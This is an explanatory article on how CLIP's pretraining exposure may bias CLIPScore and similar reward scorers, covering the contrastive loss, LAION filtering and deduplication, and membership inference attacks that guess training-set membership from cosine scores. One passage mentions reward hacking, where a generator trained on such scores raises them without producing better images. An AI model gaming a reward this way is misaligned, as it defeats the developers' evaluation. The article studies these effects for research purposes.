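# How pretraining exposure biases CLIP scores toward memorised and famous content

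## What CLIP measures and how its score became a reward

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Researchers now use the score to grade captions, pick the best of several generated images, train image generators and decide which web images go into new training sets. In each case they treat a higher score as a better match, but the score could also be higher because CLIP's training data contained the same image or subject many times.

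### Two encoders and one space

CLIP is the best-known contrastive vision-language model. Such models have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching image–text pairs similar vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Its image encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and turns them into a vector of 512 numbers. Its text encoder splits the sentence into word fragments from a vocabulary of about 49,000 and also produces a vector of 512 numbers.

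Since the two lists have the same length, each marks a direction in the same 512-dimensional space, and the angle between the directions gives a measure of likeness. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

Here c is the text vector, v is the image vector, c · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖c‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

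CLIP was first used for classification. OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, gives the example of sorting dogs from cats by comparing a photo with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and taking the label that fits better. This needs only the order of the cosines for a single picture. Most later uses of CLIP's score assume that cosines for different pictures share a scale, so that 0.31 for a picture of a dog can be compared with 0.28 for a picture of a lighthouse. Success at classification doesn't guarantee that they share one.

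### From cosine to CLIPScore

Hessel and colleagues turned the cosine into a metric for image captions. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, computed both vectors, and defined

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one, and their values ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which stretches that range to about 0 to 1 and makes the scores easier to read alongside other metrics. A caption whose vector has a cosine of 0.30 with the image vector gets 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. A cosine of 0.40 gives 1.00, and anything higher gives a score above 1, so a CLIPScore is neither a percentage nor a probability. The rescaling doesn't change the order of non-negative scores. Hessel and colleagues note in an appendix that the factor is specific to ViT-B/32, because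 other versions of CLIP may spread their cosines differently.

Later papers often report the raw cosine but still call it "CLIP score". *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists average CLIP scores between 0.2044 and 0.2763 for six image generators, which are evidently raw cosines. Five of the six lie within 0.016 of one another, so a shift of 0.01 or 0.02 in the cosine can change the generators' ranking.

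### Why researchers trusted it

Before 2021, automatic caption metrics mostly compared a machine's caption with reference captions that people had written for the same image. SPICE, for example, parses the captions into objects, attributes and relations and measures the overlap. CLIPScore needs no references. Hessel and colleagues measured how closely each metric's ranking agreed with the human one on Flickr8K-Expert, a set of about 17,000 human ratings of captions on a scale of 1 to 4. CLIPScore reached a Kendall's τ of 51.2, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement, and SPICE reached 44.9. The closest rival, ViLBERTScore-F, reached 50.1, but it used four or five human references per image.

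CLIPScore also rated a true caption above a copy with one wrong noun phrase ("bicycle" for "motorcycle", say) 87.2% of the time. It did much worse on news photographs, whose captions often name people and events that the picture alone cannot confirm. On these it matched human judgments in 65% of cases, against 93% for METEOR, an older metric that matches words against a reference caption. Hessel and colleagues advised against using CLIPScore to evaluate news captions.

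The CLIPScore paper also tested whether the metric's agreement with human judges could be due to CLIP having already seen the test images in training. It used 250 personal photographs that had never been posted online, each with two machine-written captions, and three people judged which caption was more accurate. The caption the majority chose received the higher CLIPScore in 86% of cases. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the majority in 72% of cases, and the human judges agreed with each other 93% of the time.

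This is good evidence that CLIPScore can rank captions for photographs from outside the training data, but weak evidence about the absolute value of the score. The test compares two captions for the same picture, so if exposure raised the cosine of every caption for a training image by the same amount, the test would not detect it. Hessel and colleagues wrote that their set-up could not definitively rule out memorisation as a reason for CLIP's success.

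### The scorers that grew out of CLIP

CLIPScore began as a way to judge captions for existing photographs. As text-to-image generators spread, researchers also used it to judge images made from a given prompt, but it did less well at this. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who typed a prompt into a web app, received two images and picked the one they preferred. CLIP-H, a larger version of the model, predicted those choices with 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for a random classifier. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked first by CLIP score but fourth by human judgement.

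The usual remedy was to train CLIP further on human preferences. Kirstain and colleagues did this with 583,747 examples from their app, which took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. The resulting scorer, PickScore, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, slightly above the 68.0% that human annotators reached when guessing what another user wanted. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, adjusted the later layers of a similar CLIP model, ViT-H/14, using 645,090 choices by hired annotators. Their scorer, HPSv2, predicted preferences on their own test set with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the unadjusted model.

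Both scorers still multiply a text vector by an image vector. Both started from CLIP's pretrained weights and trained for 4,000 more steps, a small amount of training compared with CLIP's pretraining. Any effects of pretraining exposure on CLIP's vectors may well persist in theirs, but this is an inference from how the scorers were built, and only measurement can confirm it.

The LAION aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP, but it estimates how attractive people would find an image. Its only input is the image's CLIP vector, so a high aesthetic score is not evidence that the image matches the prompt.

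| Scorer | Model underneath | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2.5 × cosine, with negative values set to zero |
| PickScore | CLIP-H plus user preferences | Scaled product of text and image vectors |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 plus annotator preferences | Product of text and image vectors × 100 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L, image side only | Estimated attractiveness |
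| ImageReward | BLIP | Learned preference score |
| VQAScore | Usually CLIP-FlanT5 | Probability of the answer "Yes", from 0 to 1 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | Learned preference score |

The models in the last three rows depart from CLIP to different degrees. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, another image–text model, after it proved more accurate than CLIP in their trials (65.1% against 63.0% with the same amount of preference data). In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a larger model that processes images and text together, because they considered the features extracted by CLIP and BLIP less comprehensive.

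VQAScore asks a model whether the image shows the text and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It is only partly independent of CLIP, because *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced the metric, joined a CLIP image encoder to a language model, FlanT5. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also reports VQAScore results with GPT-4o in their place, which distinguished better between generators. Removing CLIP entirely does not remove the problem of exposure. BLIP and Qwen2-VL had their own pretraining data, and the counts in that data would matter for those scorers.

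CLIP also has limits with word order. The Winoground benchmark pairs captions that use the same words in a different order, so a scorer has to distinguish who is doing what to whom. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports Winoground scores of 7.8 for CLIPScore, 6.8 for PickScore and 46.0 for VQAScore. It attributes the low scores to "bag-of-words encodings", which capture the things a sentence mentions far better than how those things relate. A score based on such encodings depends heavily on recognising the things named, and one would expect pretraining exposure to affect that recognition.

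### What the score does today

Hessel and colleagues suggested in 2021 that CLIPScore might serve as a reward for training caption generators. The term "reward model" now commonly means any model that gives outputs a numerical score for use in training, selection or evaluation. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that such scores are used at every stage of image generation, from assembling the training data to choosing the final picture.

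*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how the makers of LAION and DataComp, two large public collections of image–text pairs, use CLIP scores to filter training data. They run a pretrained CLIP model over every candidate pair, compute the cosine similarity and keep the pairs that score well. One LAION collection held 50 billion pairs before this step, and *LAION-5B* (2022) reports 5.85 billion in the finished dataset. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) gives a rule that removes every image with visible text, then keeps pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetic score above 0.45. Researchers then train new CLIP models on the remaining pairs, so the earlier model's biases can shape the new models' training data.

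In best-of-N selection, a system generates N images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared the images that several scorers ranked highest out of 64. Developers can also use the score to train the generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists recent methods that do this. DanceGRPO rewards a generator with CLIP and a later release of HPSv2, and Flow-GRPO includes PickScore among its rewards. A generator trained this way may learn to raise its score without making better images, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers also use the same scorers to report whether a generator has improved, so a scorer's errors can affect both training and evaluation.

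### Memorised images, frequent subjects and famous subjects

Exposure means how often an image or subject occurred in a model's pretraining data. People who describe content as "familiar" often conflate several claims about exposure that need different evidence.

A model has memorised a training example if it behaves differently on that example than it would have if the example had been left out of training. Suppose CLIP's training data included a photograph and its caption from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. (Xu and colleagues raise the same possibility for image generators.) CLIP has memorised the pair if it gives the pair a higher cosine than an otherwise identical model trained without it would. The pair's presence in the training data is not enough to show that CLIP has memorised it.

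Frequency is how often a subject appears across many examples. Coffee mugs are a frequent subject because a great many web pictures contain one, though hardly any individual mug is famous and CLIP need not have memorised any particular photograph of one. Frequency also depends on the collection being counted. Wu and colleagues found the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, in about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a database of what users typed into an image generator. He is far less well known than that figure might suggest, and it doesn't show how often his name appears in pretraining pairs.

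Researchers usually measure fame by Wikipedia page views. Hessel and colleagues noticed that CLIPScore confidently identified Muhammad Ali in a picture of him boxing. OpenAI reported that CLIP could name the celebrity in a photograph 59.2% of the time when choosing among 100 candidates, and 43.3% of the time among 1,000. Famous subjects also tend to appear often in CLIP's training data, partly by design, since Radford and colleagues included the names of much-searched Wikipedia articles among the queries they used to gather it. But CLIP has not necessarily memorised a given image of a famous or frequent subject. It cannot have memorised a photograph of Ali from a private album, for example, though he is famous and probably appears often in the data. It may, however, have memorised a stock photo of an unknown person that was copied to a thousand websites.

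For all three, the question is whether the score rises with exposure when the match is equally good. A portrait of a famous boxer and a portrait of a local one could each have the correct name as its caption, and judges who know both men could find the captions equally accurate. If CLIP gave cosines of 0.30 for the famous boxer and 0.27 for the local one (invented figures), the CLIPScores would be 0.75 and 0.675. The 0.03 gap in cosine would be nearly twice the spread among the five closely matched generators in Xu and colleagues' comparison. The exposure effect is the part of the gap that exposure causes. Other differences may also contribute, since the famous man's portrait may be sharper or more typical of boxing pictures, and a study that only averages scores for famous and obscure subjects would include those differences too.

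Some indirect evidence makes the possibility worth taking seriously. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that when a prompt names an occupation, reward scores correlate with the share of its workers who are women, which suggests that the scorers favour images that fit common patterns. However, employment shares don't measure how often something appears in pretraining data, and the finding concerns who appears in the image more than how well known the subject is.

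The lower score for the local boxer also seems defensible as a measure of what the model has learned. No name is visible in his portrait, and a model that never had the chance to connect his name with his face cannot match the name in the caption to his face. The lower score is still a problem when it is used as a reward, because an accurate portrait of him scores lower than an equally accurate portrait of the champion.

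## How repetition in the training data can raise or lower a score

CLIP's training data contained some subjects far more often than others. How this repetition affects the score depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces step by step. CLIP's loss can push a frequent pair's cosine up or hold it down.

### How OpenAI chose the training pairs

Radford and colleagues built CLIP's training set, WebImageText, by searching for image–text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The base list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added two-word phrases whose words occur together much more often than by chance, the names of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any entries not already listed from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They took at most 20,000 pairs for each query to keep common queries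 from dominating the dataset.

Under these rules, a boxer whose article was searched for often had his own query, while pictures of a local boxer could enter the dataset only if their captions contained some other query, such as "boxing" or his first name. But few queries can have reached the limit of 20,000 pairs, because the dataset held 400 million pairs, an average of 800 for each of the 500,000 queries. If every query had supplied 20,000 different pairs, the dataset would have held 10 billion.

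OpenAI never released WebImageText, so outsiders cannot count its contents. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest substitute, MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction based on OpenAI's published description. Its list of 500,000 entries includes 61,235 Wikipedia titles (about 12%). The researchers could not find search volumes for articles, so they used page views from 26 randomly chosen days and estimated the cut-off for inclusion. The reconstruction therefore gives a fair idea of how many titles OpenAI used, but not of exactly how famous a subject had to be.

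They then matched the list against the text of 1.6 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 114,000 entries had no matches, while 16,000 had more than 20,000 each and accounted for about 95% of all matches. The word "photo" matched 54 million texts.

The limit of 20,000 flattens this distribution, but less than it seems to. MetaCLIP gives a pair one chance of selection for each entry its caption matches, and keeps the pair if any of them succeeds. The chance through "photo" is about one in 2,700. If an entry has fewer than 20,000 matches, all of them are kept, so a caption that combines "photo" with the name of a small village always stays in. Xu, Xie and colleagues write that only 20,000 texts containing "photo" remain, but their algorithm must leave more. Similarly, a picture of Muhammad Ali can enter through his name, through "boxing" or through the name of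 the arena. The limit applies to each entry's contribution, so a subject's concept frequency (the number of pairs in which it appears) can exceed it.

### Copies and filtering in LAION

Researchers outside OpenAI have often trained CLIP models on LAION's collections, which are open to inspection. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe removing duplicates from the first of these collections by comparing web addresses and alt text, the description that a web page supplies for an image. This catches repeated links, but a news photograph that many sites store at their own addresses would probably count as a new item each time.

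Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, later looked for copies by comparing the images themselves. They searched the English part of LAION-5B, about two billion images. They compressed each image's CLIP vector, searched for its nearest neighbours and marked as duplicates those that were almost equally close. Their three searches found between 625 and 682 million duplicates, which they rounded to 700 million, or about a third of the collection. They estimated that 91% or 92% of the marked images were real duplicates, and expected to have missed others. They also used CLIP vectors as the standard for checking these results, so they counted images with nearly identical CLIP vectors, some of which may differ in ways a person would notice.

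The copies are also unevenly spread, with one image occurring more than 5,000 times and another about 2,000 times. Webster and colleagues gave the captions of a hundred of the most duplicated images to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data. It reproduced some of the images exactly. For one caption about Sylvester Stallone, it produced the same training photograph from every random starting point they used. It did not reproduce other heavily duplicated images exactly, and they concluded that the number of copies is only one of several factors. They suspected that variation in the captions attached to the copies also matters. They tested a generator rather than CLIP's score, but their results suggest that a duplicate count should not be treated as a count of memorised images.

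LAION has since replaced the collection with Re-LAION-5B. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the new version followed the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material and holds about 5.5 billion pairs. That is some 350 million fewer than before. Even if every removed pair had been a duplicate, about half of the duplicates that Webster and colleagues estimated would remain.

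LAION also filtered its image-text pairs with earlier CLIP models. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann and colleagues dropped every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* used a threshold of 0.28 for English text, with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the same version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses. For other languages, it used a threshold of 0.26 with a multilingual version of CLIP.

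In the invented example of the two boxers, a filter with a threshold of 0.28 keeps the champion's portrait (cosine 0.30) and removes the local man's equally accurate one (0.27). A model trained on the filtered data then has even fewer chances to learn the local man's face. If the first model instead gave rare subjects higher cosines, the same filter would favour them. Xu, Xie and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as a form of distillation, because it passes on information that the first CLIP model learned from WebImageText. LAION's English pairs all have high ViT-B/32 cosines because the filter removed the others, so a high average among them is not evidence that training raised their scores.

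### What the loss does with a pair

CLIP trains on batches of N pairs, and Radford and colleagues set N to 32,768. For every batch, the model computes the cosine between each image and each text, including the mismatched combinations. Write s(i, k) for the cosine between image i and text k, so that s(i, i) belongs to a true pair. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, write the loss in a form equivalent to this:

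L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(k,i)/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text i out of all the images in the batch. The loss is low when both probabilities are close to 1. It is called symmetric because it weights the image-to-text and text-to-image directions equally.

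The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probabilities. The cosines are divided by τ, so a small τ magnifies their differences. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 over one rival text makes the right text about 150 times as probable as that rival. CLIP learns τ during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01, because training became unstable otherwise.

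The gradient shows how strongly one training step pushes each cosine. Let P(i, k) be the probability that the model gives to text k for image i. For the half of the loss that picks texts, *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) gives the gradients as

∂Lᵢ/∂s(i,i) = −(1/τ) Σₖ≠ᵢ P(i,k)  and  ∂Lᵢ/∂s(i,k) = P(i,k)/τ for every k other than i.

Training raises the cosine of the true pair and lowers the others. The upward pull is proportional to the total probability on the wrong texts, so it weakens as the right text's probability rises. Suppose the true pair has a cosine of 0.30 and τ is 0.01. If all 32,767 other texts have a cosine of 0.20 with the image, the right text has a probability of 40%. If they have a cosine of 0.15, it has a probability of 99%, and the pull is about 60 times weaker. Once a pair's probability is this high, more copies of it add little to its score.

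The loss depends only on differences between cosines. Adding 0.05 to every cosine in the batch would leave it unchanged, so nothing in training gives a cosine of 0.30 a fixed meaning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that a loss which works in only one direction also leaves an arbitrary term for each input. If training raised one image's cosine with every text by the same amount, the half of the loss that picks a text for each image would not change. Only the other half, which picks an image for each text, would limit the increase. The CLIPScore paper's test on personal photographs could not detect this kind of shift.

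### Why the best possible score can fall with frequency

The loss also has a known minimum. Uesaka and colleagues consider batches of unlimited size and a scoring function that can take any form. They restate an earlier result that the loss is then as low as possible when the scaled similarity is

s(x, y)/τ = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

Here p(x, y) is the probability of drawing image x together with text y from the training data, p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of drawing each one, whatever it is paired with, and the logarithm is natural. The expression on the right, without the constant, is the pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more often the image and text occur together than they would if images and texts were paired at random. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) connects the same ratio to older word-embedding methods,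 which approximate pointwise mutual information between words.

For a dataset of M pairs, the ratio is M times the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the product of the number of times the image occurs and the number of times the text occurs. If the image and text never occur with anything else, these three counts are equal, so the ratio is M divided by the number of copies and falls as copies are added. With 400 million pairs, the log of the ratio is log(400,000,000) ≈ 19.8 for such a pair that occurs once and log(400,000) ≈ 12.9 for one that occurs 1,000 times. Multiplying the difference of 6.9 by a temperature of 0.01 gives the rare pair a cosine advantage of 0.069. Radford and colleagues allowed no temperature below 0.01, so any other temperature they allowed would make the predicted gap larger. A gap of 0.069 is more than four times the spread of 0.016 among the five closely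 matched generators in the ImageReward comparison.

The table works through some other patterns of repetition in the same way.

| Pattern in 400 million pairs | Times the pair occurs | Times the image occurs | Times the text occurs | Logarithm of the ratio | Cosine relative to the first row, at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pair, seen once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Exclusive pair, seen 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12.9 | −0.069 |
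| Copied image with a different caption each time | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 | −0.069 |
| One of 20,000 different images with the same caption | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 9.9 | −0.099 |
| Copied image with a stock caption that other images share | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8.3 | −0.115 |

The fourth row is close to the case of a frequent subject. The formula gives a caption that fits 20,000 pictures a lower score with each of them than it gives a caption that fits only one, because the shared caption does little to identify which picture it belongs to. Suppose the champion's name were the whole caption of 20,000 different photographs and the local boxer's name the whole caption of 100. The formula would score the local boxer's portraits about 0.053 higher, the reverse of the gap in the invented example, so the theory does not predict that frequency simply raises a score.

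The comparison between the first two rows needs a qualification, because the loss is at its minimum when the cosines follow the formula but may have other minima too. Suppose an image and caption occur only with each other, and the model already gives all mismatched combinations negligible probability. If two copies of the pair fall into one batch, the image has the same cosine with both copies of its caption. Each copy then gets a probability of one half, whether the cosine is 0.2 or 0.3, so the loss does not lower the cosine. The formula fixes the relative level of two pairs only when shared images or captions link them, directly or through a chain of other pairs. On the web they often do. A widely copied photograph will sometimes carry an unusual caption, and if its usual caption is in the same batch, that caption counts as wrong and the loss pushes its cosine with the photograph down.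 This almost never happens to a pair that occurs once.

### Why real training can favour what is common

The formula applies to a model that has minimised the loss, and Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why a trained model may not have done so. The optimisation problem is non-convex, so training can settle on a worse solution. The cosine of two vectors with a limited number of dimensions also cannot reproduce every possible pattern of pointwise mutual information. A model with 512 numbers per image cannot fit all 400 million pairs exactly. Because the loss is an average over training examples, a poor score for a pair with 1,000 copies adds 1,000 times as much to the loss as an equally poor score for a pair that occurs once.

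A pair that occurs only once in the data also gets few training updates. Radford and colleagues went through the data 32 times, which takes about 390,000 steps at their batch size. The pair appears in 32 of those steps, about 12,000 steps apart on average, whereas a pair with 1,000 copies supplies 32,000 updates. A rare pair may therefore score well below what the formula gives, because training stopped before its cosine had risen that far.

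The size of this disadvantage should depend on what the model has to learn from the pair. A photograph of a dog in the snow benefits from all the other pictures of dogs and of snow, even if the model trains on it only 32 times. A person's name is a more arbitrary label, and a model can learn which face it belongs to only from pairs that contain both. If exposure raises scores, the effect should be clearest for names, individual works of art and particular places.

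An experiment with MetaCLIP gives some indirect evidence that repeated updates matter. Xu, Xie and colleagues trained one model on their 400 million balanced pairs and another on the full pool of 1.6 billion matched pairs, with no limit on the number of pairs per entry. Both models processed 12.8 billion examples, which is 32 passes through the smaller set but only 8 through the larger one. Captions with rarer terms, which probably include many names of bird species, therefore got about a quarter as many updates in the unbalanced run. The model trained on the full pool had an accuracy of 50.8% on CUB, a test of telling bird species apart, compared with 63.4% for the model trained on balanced data. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, it reached 61.9%, compared with 65.5%. But the balance of subjects in each batch also changed, and the experiment measured accuracy, not the raw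 score, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from fewer updates or whether the cosines fell.

### How common subjects compete with themselves

Training in batches puts common subjects at a disadvantage that a count of updates doesn't capture. A subject with 20,000 pairs in 400 million appears about 1.6 times in an average batch of 32,768. When a picture of the subject comes up, there is roughly an 80% chance that the batch contains at least one other pair about the same subject. The loss treats the other pair's caption as wrong for this picture, even if it describes the picture well.

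When two captions in a batch name the same famous athlete, the name doesn't help the model tell them apart. The part of the update that would move the picture closer to the name largely cancels out, and what remains concerns the details that differ, such as the year, the opponent or the colour of the athlete's shorts. For a subject with 100 image-caption pairs, a second pair turns up in fewer than one batch in a hundred. The name alone is then usually enough to identify the right caption, so the whole update can link the name to the picture. The model may therefore learn more about a rare name from each appearance than it does about a common one, although the rare name appears far less often.

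Each batch contains only a small share of the subjects in the training data, which also reduces the advantage of common subjects over rare ones. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that ImageNet's classes were very unevenly represented in several web datasets, and that the distribution was similar across them. But CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on the class's frequency than ordinary classifiers' accuracy did, and the number of images CLIP assigned to a class was almost unrelated to frequency. They attributed part of this to the batches. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step. When they trained CLIP on a small captioned version of ImageNet, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 classes, and a much larger web dataset has far more subjects than any batch can hold.

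To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with a random subset of the classes at each step. The classifiers' predictions became less biased towards frequent classes, and came close to the balance of a CLIP model trained on simple captions like "a photo of a dog". Batches of limited variety can therefore reduce a bias towards common classes, at least in small models. They don't always remove it, because more extreme imbalance in the data still made CLIP more biased in the same series of experiments. Wen and colleagues counted correct answers and predictions per class, which depend only on the order of the cosines for each picture, so their results don't show whether the raw score differs between classes.

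Exact copies and frequent subjects may behave differently. If a photograph has 1,000 copies, only about 8% of the batches that contain it include more than one copy, and even then the loss hardly lowers its cosine if the captions are identical. It gets 32,000 updates with little to counteract them. A subject with 20,000 different photographs gets more updates in total, but most of them happen in batches where other photographs of the same subject compete with it. This suggests that exposure is more likely to raise scores for copied images than for common subjects. The formulas don't give the sizes of these opposing effects in a finished model, so even the direction of the exposure effect has to be measured.

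## Do images from the training set score higher?

The most direct way to measure an exposure effect is to compare image-text pairs that a model trained on (members) with pairs that it did not train on (non-members). Security researchers already do this in membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. People can use these attacks to check, for instance, whether a company trained on their pictures without permission. If an attack can infer membership from CLIP's cosine alone, members and non-members must differ in score.

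### Guessing membership from the cosine

Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*. The strongest attacks on smaller models use shadow models, which are imitations of the target, often hundreds of them, that the attacker trains with and without the example. Doing this for CLIP would take far too much compute, so they used a simple rule that classifies an image-text pair as a member of the training set if the cosine between its image and text vectors exceeds a threshold. They expected members to have higher cosines than pairs the model had not been trained on, because training raises the cosines of true pairs.

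The tests used openly available models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned web images. The non-members for each model came from the three datasets it had not trained on among LAION-400M, CC12M, the smaller CC3M and MS-COCO.

They mainly report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also counted how many members the rule flagged when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of non-members.

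| Model | Trained on | AUC, cosine alone | Members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 0.746 | 7.2% | 0.763 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 0.759 | 7.6% | 0.790 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 0.788 | 4.9% | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 0.665 | 2.2% | 0.745 |
| ResNet-101 | CC12M | 0.685 | 3.6% | 0.731 |
| ViT-B/32 | CC12M | 0.696 | 4.0% | 0.705 |

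Members scored higher on average for every model. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs imply that the members' average was between 0.6 and 1.1 standard deviations above the non-members'. But the two groups overlap so heavily that a threshold that flagged only 1% of non-members missed more than 92% of members. A high cosine is therefore poor evidence that any particular pair was in the training data.

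The last column of the table uses a second observation. When Ko and colleagues cropped, rotated or otherwise altered the images, members lost more similarity than non-members. They added these losses to the original cosine:

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) + Σₖ [cos(x, y) − cos(Tₖ(x), y)]

Here x is the image, y is the text, and Tₖ(x) is the image after the k-th alteration. The new score raised the AUC by 0.007 to 0.080.

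A memorised image might well behave this way, because the model would have fitted its vector to that exact picture. But if an alteration reduces every cosine by the same proportion, pairs with higher cosines also fall further. With a 10% reduction, a pair at 0.32 loses 0.032 and a pair at 0.25 loses 0.025, whether or not the model trained on them. Comparing members and non-members that started from the same cosine would help to separate the two explanations, but Ko and colleagues did not do this.

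### Members and non-members from different datasets

The gap in the table does not isolate the effect of training-set membership, because the two groups came from different collections with different kinds of pictures and captions.

For the LAION models, the CLIP filter is the most obvious problem. Every member in the test had already scored at least 0.3 with an earlier CLIP model. CC3M and COCO are older than CLIP, so their pairs didn't have to pass such a filter. A new CLIP model would probably score LAION's pairs higher than theirs even if it had trained on none of them.

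The difference between the two sets of models also fits this explanation. Membership is usually easier to detect in models that overfit, or fit their training examples much better than new ones. Ko and colleagues thought their CC12M models overfitted more than the LAION models, but the attack worked less well on the CC12M models.

The filter does not explain the CC12M results as easily, because the non-members included LAION pairs that had passed it, and the members still scored higher. But a model trained on CC12M also learns what CC12M's pictures and captions are usually like, which could raise the cosine of any pair from that source, including pairs the model never trained on. Training a model on part of CC12M and using the rest as non-members could test this.

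Ko and colleagues say they did not split LAION into members and non-members because the public models had trained on all of it and their own models, trained on a smaller subset, performed much worse. This reason does not apply to CC12M, since they trained several of the CC12M models themselves. None of their experiments, including those in the appendices, splits a single dataset this way.

Their most successful attack trains a classifier on the image and text vectors, using known non-members and presumed members chosen from the mixed pool for their high cosines. On the LAION models it reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 and flagged 72% to 76% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. When they instead chose the presumed members at random from the pool, the attack on ViT-L/14 still flagged 70.7% of members, compared with 72.0% for their recommended setting. The classifier may therefore have learned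 mostly to recognise LAION's pictures and captions.

One comparison in the appendix suggests that training on an image itself helps raise its score. Ko and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 on CC12M, and the cosine attack reached an AUC of 0.786 on it, compared with 0.665 on the downloaded model with the same architecture and dataset. Their model was slightly worse at recognising objects (about 31% accuracy on ImageNet, versus 35%), so the higher AUC is unlikely to come from better matching in general. When they added a penalty on large weights, which discourages overfitting, the AUC fell to 0.677. But accuracy also fell, to 13.7%, so this model may have been worse at matching pictures with captions in general.

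### The LAION-MI comparison

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) warned of the same problem in attacks on image generators in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, and built a dataset, LAION-MI, to reduce it. They attacked Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the English part of LAION-5B. They took members from that part and non-members from the part with captions in other languages, which LAION had machine-translated into English. They then rejected about 75% of the candidate non-members because CLIP's image vectors suggested that the English part contained copies of them.

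Even after this step, a simple classifier could distinguish the two groups' captions with 90% accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues trained a series of these classifiers and kept only the members that every one misclassified as non-members, until a new classifier did little better than chance. Since two parts of one collection differed this much, LAION and COCO probably differ more.

*Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) used LAION-MI to test a new attack on Stable Diffusion and reported CLIP similarity for members and non-members of the training set. Members had a mean similarity of 0.2698 (standard deviation 0.0389), compared with 0.2411 (standard deviation 0.0526) for non-members. Using similarity to guess membership gave an AUC of 0.668. The paper describes the non-members as coming from a later crawl, which conflicts with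 Dubiński and colleagues' account of how they built LAION-MI.

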